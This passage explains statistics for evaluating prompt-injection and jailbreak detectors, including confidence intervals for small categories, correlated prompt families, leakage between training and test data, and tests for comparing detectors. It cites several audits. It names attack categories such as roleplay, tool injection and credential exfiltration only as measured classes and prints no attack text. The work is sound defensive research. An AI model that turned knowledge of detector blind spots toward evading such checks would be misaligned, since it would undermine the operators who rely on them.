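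The design favored the Bayesian intervals because their prior was the same uniform distribution from which the true rates were drawn, which guaranteed correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tested rates from other distributions, such as one representing a model expected to do well, and Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as Wald's. The Wilson interval's good result is more informative because it uses no prior. The even spread of true rates probably also understates how poorly the Wald interval performs for detectors, whose rates are often close to 100%, where it does worst.

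Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to know in advance how many questions are enough. They also argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse in large samples. For a single detection rate, the Wilson interval is therefore the better choice, since it takes one line of code.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) reports further simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also warns against bootstrap intervals, which Bowyer and colleagues had found unreliable. The paper's software, evalstats, chooses a method automatically but reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so neither roleplay nor tool injection in the running example would get an interval.

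Arawjo needed a minimum sample size for the software's guarantees and chose 15, partly because false positives in hypothesis tests are hardest to control at about that size without losing the power to detect real differences. That is a sensible reason not to run a test on eight prompts, but a weaker reason to withhold an interval, because readers can see from 68–100% how little eight prompts establish. Readers are worse off if the evaluator omits the interval but still prints the 100%.

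### Categories with no errors

To calculate an ordinary bootstrap interval, an evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting detection rates form the interval. If a detector flags 7 of 12 prompts, the interval is about 33–83%, which looks reasonable. If it flags 8 of 8, every new sample also consists of eight flagged prompts, so every rate is 100% and the interval has no width. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the original results contain no misses to draw.

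This failure is common with good detectors. A detector with a true rate of 90% flags all eight prompts in 43% of samples (0.9⁸), and in those samples both the bootstrap and Wald intervals exclude the true rate.

For a category with no errors, there is a simple approximation known as the rule of three. Suppose the true miss rate is m. The probability of no misses in n attacks is (1 − m)^n. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

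- (1 − m)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05) = −3.00
- m ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small

By the rule of three, a detector that makes no errors on n prompts probably has a true error rate below 3/n. Both of Shire and Kim's neural detectors caught all 200 roleplay attacks in their test set, so the true miss rate on such attacks could be as high as 1.5%. For the eight tool injections, the rule gives a limit of 37.5%. The exact limit is 31.2%; the approximation overstates it when n is small.

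The rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, which raises the numerator from 3 to about 3.7. For 8 of 8, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit is therefore 63%, while the exact one-sided limit is 69%. Both are valid, but an evaluator should state which one a report uses.

The rule of three also applies to harmless prompts. ShieldGemma flagged none of the 339 sentences in NotInject, so its false-positive rate on sentences like these is probably below 0.9%. A reported zero is more useful with an upper limit beside it. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of language models' advice, reports a Wilson upper limit of 5.6% for failures that appeared in none of 65 responses from one model. This is slightly more cautious than the 4.6% from the rule of three.

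### Six suspicious documents

Rai's fine-tuned detector, nokast-secureRAG, labels each document safe, malicious or "suspicious". The suspicious class is for text that reads like an instruction and doesn't fit the user's question but isn't clearly an attack. Only six test documents belonged to this class, and the detector labeled one of them correctly.

| True label | Documents | Labeled correctly | 95% Wilson interval |
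|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 311 | 99.4% | 97.7–99.8% |
| Safe | 342 | 97.4% | 95.1–98.6% |
| Suspicious | 6 | 16.7% | 3.0–56.4% |

The data set began with 5,233 documents written by a language model, 200 of them suspicious. Rai reserved 240 documents for the judgment-flip test and divided the rest roughly 80/10/10 between training, validation and ordinary testing. If the suspicious documents were split the same way, about 20 of them went into the test set. A second, larger language model then labeled every document without seeing the first model's label, and Rai set aside the 260 on which the two disagreed. Six suspicious test documents remained, so about 14 of the 20 were probably among those set aside.

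The paper doesn't give the number of suspicious test documents before this step, but the other counts fit the estimate. The test set lost 81 documents in all. Rai reports that disagreements broke about half of the 120 judgment-flip pairs, which would account for around 60 of the lost documents. That leaves about 21 from the ordinary test documents, and Rai notes that the disputes were concentrated in the suspicious class.

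Rai removed about 14 disputed prompts, and the six that remain are probably clearer examples than those, as in other test sets that exclude disputed prompts. The Wilson interval can't account for this difference.

Of the other five documents, the detector labeled four malicious and one safe. An operator who blocks both suspicious and malicious documents would therefore have stopped five of the six, a detection rate of 83% with an interval of 44–97%. The rate is thus 17% or 83%, depending on whether the operator needs the exact label or only a block, and neither estimate is precise enough to be much use.

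Overall accuracy barely reflects the detector's performance on the suspicious class. The detector labeled 97.4% of all 659 documents correctly, and perfect results on the suspicious class would have raised this by less than one percentage point. Rai says that the class has too few documents to support a strong claim, and that readers should not take the overall accuracy as evidence about it.

### Attack types with five records or fewer

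Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own detector, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to external tools. CASCADE checks text against hand-written rules and known examples, and a language model can review unclear cases. CASCADE then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person.

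The audit covers 5,000 records, of which 3,479 are attacks. Without the language-model review, CASCADE flagged 94.8% of the attacks if referrals count as flags, and 0.8% if only blocked texts count. The authors break the results down into 31 attack types, counting referrals as flags. Two of the types, labeled "indirect" and "direct", contain 97.5% of the attacks. Two more have six records each, and the other 27 have five or fewer, including 15 with just one.

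| Attack type | Flagged | Reported rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 2,599 of 2,676 | 97.1% | 96.4–97.7% |
| Direct | 624 of 717 | 87.0% | 84.4–89.3% |
| Parameter abuse | 4 of 6 | 66.7% | 30–90% |
| System-prompt attacks from GitHub | 4 of 5 | 80.0% | 38–96% |
| Credential exfiltration | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| Cross-tenant access | 1 of 1 | 100% | 21–100% |
| Hidden capability | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0–79% |

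A type with one record can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. Each of the seven types with a reported rate of 0% has only one record. The intervals for 0 of 1 and 1 of 1 overlap from 21% to 79%, so the table is not evidence that CASCADE is better at detecting cross-tenant access than hidden capabilities. Even five detections out of five are compatible with a true rate below 60%.

Rates based on so few records can be misleading. CASCADE flagged all five records labelled "pre-approval prompt injection" and missed the only one labelled "pre-approval injection". Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş think both labels refer to the same kind of attack. If so, the table reports rates of 100% and 0% for one attack type, and the combined result is 5 of 6, with a confidence interval of 44–97%.

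The Wilson formula still works when a category has few prompts. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents that operate computers, found in simulations that the coverage of Wilson intervals stayed near 95% even with a single attempt at each task configuration. The intervals keep this coverage by being very wide, so an interval calculated from a single record rules out very little.

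Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş treat results for any type with fewer than 20 records as descriptive only, and say the 31 types are too unbalanced to support estimates. They also warn that the intervals describe only the sampling uncertainty within their collection. They developed CASCADE and chose its thresholds on the same 5,000 records, so performance on new attacks could be worse than any of the intervals suggest. Many records also reuse the same text, which makes the intervals for the large types too narrow.

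### False-positive rates and low thresholds

The same formulas apply to harmless prompts, with false alarms in place of detections. The detector in the running example flagged 5 of 20 creative requests, so its false-positive rate on them could be anywhere from 11% to 47%. A story-writing application that used it could block anywhere from about one in nine harmless requests to almost half.

The overall FPR of 2.5% comes from 480 prompts and has an interval of 1.4–4.3%. If 1% of traffic is attacks and the detection rate is 91.7%, precision falls from 39% at the lower limit to 18% at the upper limit, even across this small range of FPRs.

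The Wald interval is a poor choice here too, because false-positive rates are close to zero. Brown and colleagues found that at a true rate of 0.5%, its coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 observations to 79.2% with 592.

A low fixed FPR adds another source of uncertainty, because the evaluator has to estimate the threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets a threshold for a 1% FPR on 585 harmless tool outputs. One percent of 585 is 5.85, so the detector may flag at most five outputs. The threshold must therefore be above the sixth-highest harmless score and no higher than the fifth-highest. The other 579 outputs don't affect it as long as their scores stay lower.

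Two of the study's detectors were general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to judge whether a tool output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. Their detection rates on the 432 injected outputs were almost the same, but the uncertainty in those rates differed.

| Language model | Detection rate at 1% FPR | 95% bootstrap interval |
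|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 52.5–62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 26.6–75.2% |

If the threshold for Llama had been fixed beforehand, the Wilson interval for 55.3% of 432 outputs would have been 51–60%. The bootstrap interval is much wider because a few harmless outputs had very high scores. A new sample of harmless outputs might contain none of them, or several, and the threshold would move a long way. On a second set, with 975 harmless and 720 injected outputs, the bootstrap interval was still 33–80%.

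The bootstrap can include the uncertainty in the threshold, which a formula for a single proportion leaves out. The evaluator has to resample the harmless prompts as well as the attacks, and set the threshold again each time. But the result still depends on a handful of extreme scores. If the original harmless prompts happen to include no high-scoring ones, the resamples won't either.

The threshold may also miss the intended FPR on new prompts. Five false alarms in 585 give a Wilson interval of 0.4–2.0%. This is only a rough guide, because the evaluator chose the threshold to produce that count, but it suggests that the true rate could be twice the target. *PVDetector*'s threshold, which allows one false alarm in 100 harmless queries, is much less certain, with an interval of 0.2–5.4%. An operator who relied on that threshold to keep false alarms at 1% could see five times as many.

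## Test prompts that are not independent

The confidence intervals for the running example treat the 12 roleplay attacks as independent draws. Suppose instead that the evaluator found three attack templates and had a language model write four wordings of each. The detector flagged all four wordings of template A, two of template B and one of template C, so the detection rate is still 7 of 12.

The four wordings of template A share a persona, a scene and an excuse for dropping the rules. Whatever made the detector flag one of them probably made it flag the others, so the last three add little information. The 12 prompts test only three ideas for a roleplay attack. That would be enough to learn how the detector handles rewordings of these three templates, but a security team needs to know how it handles attacks that other people will write.

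Many test sets are built from templates. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which proposes several detection techniques, includes a test of 200 attacks made from five templates. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, earlier benchmarks typically contain 100 to 1,000 attacks and rely on fixed templates. Their contest produced 208,095 distinct prompts from 839 participants. Each record includes a team ID, so an evaluator can group the prompts by team.

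### The design effect

A prompt family is a group of test prompts derived from one source text or template. The intra-family correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the detector's results on two prompts from the same family, counting a flagged attack as 1 and a missed one as 0. It is 0 if the two results are independent, and 1 if the detector always flags or misses a whole family. At a detection rate of 58% and ρ = 0.5, a detector that has flagged one prompt has a 79% chance of flagging another from the same family. If it missed the first, the chance is 29%.

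For n prompts in families of m, with a true detection rate p,

variance of the measured rate = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the variance for independent prompts multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. The (m − 1)ρ term arises because each result is correlated with those of the m − 1 other prompts in its family, so their deviations tend to add up instead of canceling out. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would provide as much information.

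For the roleplay attacks, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the effective sample size is 12/2.5 = 4.8. The evaluator can use 4.8 instead of 12 in the Wilson formula.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval for 58.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 32–81% |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 6.9 | 26–85% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 22–88% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 16–91% |

Writing more paraphrases barely helps. With 100 wordings of each template, the evaluator would have 300 prompts, but at ρ = 0.5 the effective sample size would be only 5.9. It can never exceed 6, the number of families divided by ρ. Treating the 300 prompts as independent would give an interval of about 53–64%, while the corrected interval is 24–86%. Twelve unrelated templates with one wording each would have an effective sample size of 12, about twice that of the 300 prompts.

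Even a weak correlation within families matters when the families are large. Shire and Kim wrote their 600 hard-benign prompts in eight families of 75, each on a theme such as security education. If ρ were only 0.05, the design effect would be 4.7, and the 600 prompts would be equivalent to about 128 independent ones. Their bootstrap interval for DeBERTa's FPR on these prompts, 44.7–51.5%, comes from resampling individual prompts, so at that ρ it would be less than half as wide as it should be. The correction is needed only if the evaluator wants to generalize from these eight themes to a wider range of harmless language.

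### Cluster bootstrap and clustered standard errors

With many families, an evaluator can estimate the uncertainty from the test results without assuming a value for ρ. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole families instead of single prompts:

1. Draw families at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many families as the test set.
2. Include every prompt from each family, and include them twice if the family came up twice.
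3. Repeat this and take the middle 95% of the detection rates, as in the ordinary bootstrap.

A clustered standard error is a formula for the same purpose. For the roleplay attacks:

1. Subtract the overall rate, 7/12, from each result.
2. Add up the differences within each family. The totals are +1.67 for template A, −0.33 for B and −1.33 for C.
3. Square the totals and add them, which gives 4.67.
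4. Take the square root and divide by the 12 prompts, which gives 0.18.

The standard error is therefore 18 percentage points, compared with 14 if the evaluator ignores the families. If the results within a family were unrelated, the differences in step 2 would partly cancel and the totals would be smaller.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language model evaluations and gives this formula with a small correction. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same math problems in several languages. The last column here is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

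| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides less information, because it has fewer passages and the results within each passage are more alike. Miller advises reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

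### Too few families

Both methods estimate the variation between families from those in the test set, and three families are too few. In the roleplay example, 1 in 27 bootstrap samples (3.7%) contains only template C. That is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at the bottom, and the same applies to template A at the top. The interval therefore runs from the lowest family's rate to the highest, here 25% to 100%. Even an interval this wide misses the true rate whenever all three family rates fall on the same side of it. If each is equally likely to fall on either side, that happens in a quarter of samples, so the nominal 95% interval has 75% coverage.

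The clustered standard error also tends to be too small when there are few families. It is calculated from how far each family's total falls from the sample's own average, which makes the families look more alike than they are. With three families, this underestimates the variance by about a third on average. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small for three families as well, and the t distribution gives 4.3 instead. With both corrections, the interval becomes 58% plus or minus 95 points, which rules out almost nothing.

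For the eight tool injections, both methods give an interval with no width, just as the Wald interval and the ordinary bootstrap do.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured these failures on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems with many variants of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and checked how often 95% intervals contained the score for the whole pool.

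| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage if the interval ignores templates | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Qiu repeatedly drew samples of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Coverage of the cluster bootstrap fell from 91% when the sampled tasks came from eight repositories to 53% when they came from two. With one repository, coverage was zero because every resample was identical.

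### Borrowing the correlation from other results

Qiu estimates ρ from results outside the evaluated set, such as a pilot test or published results for earlier systems, then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With few sources, this brought coverage to 93–98% on GSM-Symbolic and 94–95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository.

The same estimate of ρ can help plan a test. On GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74, so with 20 templates, doubling the variants of each from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. Keeping the standard deviation below 4 points with 100 problems would require about 50 templates with two variants each. Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. With six sources, the predicted increase in standard deviation ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high.

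The roleplay category has only three templates, far below this minimum. The estimate of ρ from their own results (4, 2 and 1 flagged) is 0.33. If the detector had flagged one more wording of template B and one fewer of template C, the estimate would have been 0.75.

Predictions were most accurate when Qiu accounted for the limited number of sources. Samples of 8 repositories from the 10 available differ little from one another, and ignoring this made the predictions wrong by 13–35%. The adjustment is appropriate for estimating the score on a fixed pool, but not for estimating how a detector will perform on templates nobody has collected yet.

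A borrowed value of ρ may not fit, because ρ depends on the system as well as the test set. It was only about 0.04 for typical SWE-bench submissions and varied widely between them. None of these figures comes from an injection detector. The correction also failed when Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage as low as 76%. It may fail in the same way for an evaluator who counts an attack as successful if any of several wordings gets past the detector.

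### Wrapped texts in the CASCADE audit

The audit of the CASCADE detector shows that prompt families can bias a result as well as make it less precise. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that 3,281 of the 5,000 records (65.6%) consisted of a text inside one of five fixed wrappers, which imitate the messages around a tool call. The script that made the wrapped records no longer existed, but they traced 98.75% of them to an original elsewhere in the collection by comparing texts. Grouping each original with its copies gave 1,286 families, the largest with 11 records.

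Four of the wrappers contained only attacks and the fifth only harmless texts, so the wrapper alone determined the label. A rule that checked only for the four attack wrappers caught 72.8% of all attacks with no false alarms. CASCADE's rule engine, which has 93 hand-written patterns, caught 61.1% on its own and raised false alarms.

The same text could also be compared with and without its wrapper. For CASCADE's full pipeline without language-model review, counting referrals as flags, wrapping cut the false-positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2% on 747 harmless pairs and raised the detection rate from 86.0% to 98.0% on 2,493 attack pairs. The attack wrappers contain suspicious phrases of their own, so flagging wrapped attacks more often is partly justified. The harmless wrapper is neutral, so adding it should not have changed the verdict.

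Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş calculated intervals by resampling whole families and also reported results on the 1,255 distinct texts without a wrapper.

| Rate | All records | Wilson interval | Interval from resampling families | Distinct unwrapped texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine, FPR | 6.0% | 5.0–7.4% | 4.0–8.2% | 6.0% |
| Rule engine, detection rate | 61.1% | 59.4–62.7% | 58.1–64.0% | 43.5% |
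| Pipeline, FPR | 11.7% | 10.2–13.4% | 9.6–13.9% | 21.1% |
| Pipeline, detection rate | 94.8% | 94.0–95.5% | 93.7–95.7% | 85.8% |

Resampling families made the interval for the rule engine's FPR 1.75 times as wide, so the 1,521 harmless records were equivalent to roughly 500 independent ones. The rule engine gave each of the 747 harmless texts the same verdict with and without the wrapper, so the wrapped copies added no information about its FPR.

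The interval for the pipeline's FPR widened by only a third, partly because the wrapper changed the verdict on 144 of the 747 texts and so made results within a family less alike. But the FPR on unwrapped texts is 21.1%, far outside even the wider interval. Resampling can't correct this bias, because each new sample contains about the same share of wrapped texts. Removing exact duplicates, which made up 27% of the records, didn't correct it either and changed every rate by less than one percentage point.

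To avoid the bias, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend putting neutral wrappers around both attacks and harmless texts, recording the source of each copy, and reporting results on unwrapped texts separately. They also suggest testing a simple rule that uses only the wrapper. The same kind of check can expose other shortcuts. In an early version of the data for *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), attacks were single sentences of about 20 words and harmless documents had about 120, so a classifier could reach near-perfect accuracy using length alone. The researchers fixed this by inserting each attack into the middle of a document.

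### Variation between training runs

All these intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, for a detector that is already trained. Training is also random, so two runs on the same data can produce detectors that make different errors.

Across five training runs, Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector had an average FPR of 31.4% on the 872 hard-benign prompts from public collections, at a threshold of 0.5. Resampling the prompts gave a bootstrap interval of 28.8–34.2%, which implies a standard error of about 1.4 points. The standard deviation across the five runs was 5.3 points, almost four times as large. A sixth run could easily have had an FPR anywhere from about 21% to 42%.

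The unstable validation thresholds, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, explain little of this variation. When they replaced the 0.5 threshold, the average FPR was 32.8% and the standard deviation was 6.4 points. Shire and Kim conclude that unstable thresholds did not make performance unstable. This is true of F1, but the hard-benign FPR varied considerably with both the validation thresholds and the 0.5 threshold.

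An operator who downloads a released detector gets one fixed set of weights, so they need that detector's FPR and an interval that accounts for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. ProtectAI's released detector, for example, flagged 8.3% of the same 872 prompts, with an interval of 6.5–10.1%. Variation between training runs doesn't affect this estimate, and the average of five runs would not describe the installed detector.

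A claim about a training method must account for uncertainty from both the training runs and the choice of test prompts. For DeBERTa's five-run average, the standard error from training is 5.3/√5, or about 2.3 points, and the standard error from the choice of prompts is 1.4 points. The combined standard error is √(2.3² + 1.4²), or about 2.7 points. Testing more prompts would reduce only the 1.4 points. An operator who plans to retrain the detector should expect the full run-to-run spread of 5.3 points, because the next version will come from a single run.

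The two kinds of uncertainty can lead to different conclusions. After Shire and Kim added harmless training examples, DistilBERT's FPR on the public prompts fell by 7.1 points. Resampling the prompts gave an interval of 5.8 to 8.4 points, so these five retrained detectors were clearly better on average than the original five. But the drop varied so much between the five pairs of runs that it was not significant across them (p = 0.13). Shire and Kim rely on the comparison across runs, which is the right one for a claim about the method.

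A language model used as a detector can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. CASCADE's review model gave conflicting verdicts on 23 of 360 groups of identical texts, even at a temperature of 0, a setting meant to minimize randomness. Repeated verdicts on one prompt are not independent, so an evaluator who runs such a detector several times should average the verdicts for each prompt and then calculate the standard error across prompts, as Miller recommends for repeated answers.

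### Families split between training and test data

If an evaluator splits prompts at random, some wordings of a template may end up in the training data and others in the test set. A detector can then catch the test prompts by recognizing the template, so the measured detection rate is weak evidence of how well it detects new attacks.

Researchers usually address this by assigning each family of related prompts to one side of the train-test split. Shire and Kim did this for every paraphrase and disguised version of a source prompt. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* kept paired, nearly identical attacks together. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) studied classifiers that judge whether a model's answer is harmful. Each question appeared up to 16 times in the data because 16 models had answered it, so the researchers grouped the data by question to prevent a classifier from succeeding by memorizing questions.

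Prompt families built from different templates can still be related if the templates share a source. GSM-Symbolic has easier and harder templates based on the same original questions. When Qiu first split the data by template into a pilot and a remainder, most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the remainder. Two roleplay templates adapted from the same well-known jailbreak would cause the same problem.

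Evaluators who lack family labels can look for overlap in the text. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) counts the test prompts that share a 13-word sequence with the training data. It also measures how similar each test prompt is in meaning to its nearest training prompt, because two paraphrases of one jailbreak may share few words.

The overall detection rate can hide the effect of overlap between reference and test data. CASCADE compares incoming text with a set of reference examples, 73% of which also appeared in the test collection. Removing the shared records from the test changed the pipeline's detection rate only from 94.8% to 94.9%. But most of those records were unwrapped texts, which were the hardest to detect, so removing them also made the test easier. Among unwrapped attacks, CASCADE caught 92.4% of those in the reference set and 83.2% of the others. Abasıkeleş-Turgut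 and Gümüş note that this comparison can't prove that the overlap caused the difference.

Keeping each family of prompts on one side of the train/test split doesn't remove a style that all the families share. GPT-4o-mini wrote many of the encoded attacks and tool injections in both the training and test sets of PIDS-Bench, so Shire and Kim treat their detection rates for these two categories as upper bounds.

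A stricter test leaves a whole source or kind of attack out of training. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which AUROC was several points higher with ordinary splits than with an entire data set left out. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which studies attacks that extract private context from a model, tests separately on new content, new attack templates, and both together. A large drop on new templates but not on new content would suggest that the detector had memorized templates.

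Detectors don't always do worse on unseen families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and its detector still caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. The harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the training ones, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence about unfamiliar harmless text. Each test contained about a thousand attacks, but the detector was tested on only four new families. If each family counts as one success, the Wilson interval for 4 of 4 is 51–100% for the share of new families that the detector would handle this well.

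## Comparing categories and comparing detectors

Evaluators usually want to compare categories or detectors. A security team might ask whether its detector is really weaker on roleplay attacks than on direct overrides, or whether a second detector would catch more of them. An interval for one rate does not answer either question. The calculations below treat the prompts in each category as independent. If the prompts include families of related prompts, all of these results are less certain.

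### Two categories under one detector

The detector in the running example flagged 68 of 70 direct overrides (97.1%) and 7 of 12 roleplay attacks (58.3%), a difference of 38.8 percentage points. In 1998 the statistician Robert Newcombe proposed an interval for such a difference, built from the Wilson intervals of the two rates. If p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the measured rates, and l and u are the lower and upper Wilson limits of each, then

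- lower limit = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)
- upper limit = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

The true difference is small if the first rate is near the bottom of its interval and the second is near the top. This combination is unlikely, so the formula squares the distances from the observed rates to those limits, adds the squares, and takes the square root, which gives less than adding the distances directly. For direct overrides and roleplay, the lower limit of the difference is 38.8 − √(7.0² + 22.3²), or about 15 points, and the upper limit is about 65. The detector is weaker on roleplay attacks, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

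| Comparison | Difference | Newcombe interval | Do the two Wilson intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override − roleplay | 39 points | 15 to 65 | no |
| Encoded attack − roleplay | 32 points | 4 to 59 | yes |
| Tool injection − roleplay | 42 points | 2 to 68 | yes |
| Tool injection − direct override | 3 points | −30 to 10 | yes |

Data analysts commonly compare two rates by checking whether their intervals overlap, according to *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001). If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the rates almost certainly differ, but rates can also differ when the intervals overlap. For example, the Wilson interval for encoded attacks (74–97%) overlaps the one for roleplay (32–81%), but the interval for the difference excludes zero.

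This is because, when two intervals just touch, both true rates can equal the shared value only if both estimates are off by a full margin in opposite directions. If both rates have the same standard error, s, their 95% intervals overlap until the difference reaches 3.92s, but the interval for the difference already excludes zero at about 2.77s. In *Inference by eye*, Cumming (2008) gives a rule of thumb that the intervals for two independent averages can overlap by about half the length of one arm (the distance from the estimate to a limit) before the difference stops being significant at the 5% level. The overlap between encoded attacks and roleplay is about a third of an average arm. For tool injection and roleplay it is just under half, and the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

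In Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's audit of CASCADE, the rule engine had a precision of 95.8% and the full pipeline had a precision of 94.9%. Because the confidence intervals overlapped, they concluded that they had not established a difference. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 2.1 percentage points, which includes zero, so their conclusion holds, but narrowly. This interval is approximate, because it treats the two sets of flagged records as independent when many records belong to both.

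The Wald interval for a difference has the same weakness as the one for a single rate. It gives 14 to 70 points for tool injection minus roleplay, because it treats the perfect score on eight tool injections as certain. According to NCSS's software manual *Two Proportions*, Newcombe compared eleven methods before recommending the one based on Wilson intervals. Bowyer and colleagues agree that Newcombe's method is better than Wald's but consider it harder to implement. Once the Wilson limits are calculated, it requires only the two lines above.

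Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison for small samples. The evaluator draws many values for each rate from its posterior distribution and calculates how often one exceeds the other. With uniform priors, the probability that the detector's true rate is higher for encoded attacks than for roleplay is 98.8%. This probability is easier to explain to a security team than an interval that excludes zero, but it depends on the priors.

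### Two detectors on the same prompts

Suppose the evaluator runs a second detector on the same 12 roleplay attacks and it catches 10, including four that the first detector missed. It misses one that the first caught.

| | Second detector flags it | Second detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **First detector flags it** | 6 | 1 |
| **First detector misses it** | 4 | 1 |

Both detectors ran on the same prompts, so their results are paired, which Newcombe's formula for separate samples does not take into account. McNemar's test does, using only the prompts on which the detectors disagree. The six attacks that both caught and the one that both missed give no evidence about which detector is better. If the detectors were equally good, each of the five disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one.

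The exact version of the test calculates a p-value from this comparison. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as uneven as the observed one if there were no real difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if it is below 0.05. With b and c disagreements in each direction and n = b + c,

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, min(b, c))] / 2ⁿ

or 1 if b and c are equal. For a split of 4 to 1, p = 2 × (1 + 5)/32 = 0.375. The second detector's lead of 25 points is therefore weak evidence that it is better. A version of Newcombe's interval for paired data runs from about 11 points worse to 54 points better.

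Even a perfect second detector would not have differed significantly from the first. The two would have disagreed only on the five attacks that the first missed, and a split of 5 to 0 gives p = 0.0625. The exact test can reach significance only with at least six disagreements, and if there are exactly six, all must favor the same detector.

The mid-p test is a less strict variant. It counts only half the probability of the observed split in each tail, so for an uneven split, its p-value is the exact p-value minus C(n, b)/2ⁿ.

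| Disagreements | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0.375 | 0.219 |
| 5 to 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 8 to 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test gives a false positive. They covered 9,595 combinations of sample size and true rates, with 10 to 100 pairs and a nominal error rate of 5%. The exact test's error rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, so the test is stricter than its nominal rate implies. The mid-p test's error rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every case, although its construction does not guarantee this. The error rate of the original large-sample test, which compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution, exceeded 5% in 29% of the cases, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

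The exact test is stricter than the mid-p test, so it needs more data. To detect a true difference of 25 points with 80% probability, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test needed 43. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact test at all. They also reject the continuity-corrected test, which is about as strict as the exact test. It subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it.

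Both versions remain common. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, uses the exact test because some of its disagreement counts are small. Based on Fagerland and colleagues' evidence, mid-p would have been the better choice unless the researchers needed a guaranteed limit on the error rate. In the running example, both versions lead to the same conclusion.

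When there are many disagreements, the choice of version of the test hardly matters. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared CASCADE's rule engine with its full pipeline on 1,521 harmless records, and 143 records became false alarms while 57 stopped being false alarms. The continuity-corrected statistic is (|143 − 57| − 1)²/200 = 36.1, with p below 0.00000001. The false-positive rates differed by under six points, much less than the 25 points between the two invented detectors, but this difference is based on 200 disagreements. The p-value is too small because many of these records share a source text. Even if the 200 disagreements carried only a third as much information, the statistic would still be about 12 and the result clearly significant.

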